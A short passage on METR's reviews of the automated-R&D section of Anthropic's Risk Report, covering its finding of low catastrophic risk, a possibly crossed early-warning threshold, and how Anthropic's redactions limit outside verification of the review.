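METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold helps keep a case current because crossing it should prompt a new assessment before the main conclusion becomes false.

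Greater access also made the review harder for others to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but have to rely on METR's judgement about what it shows.
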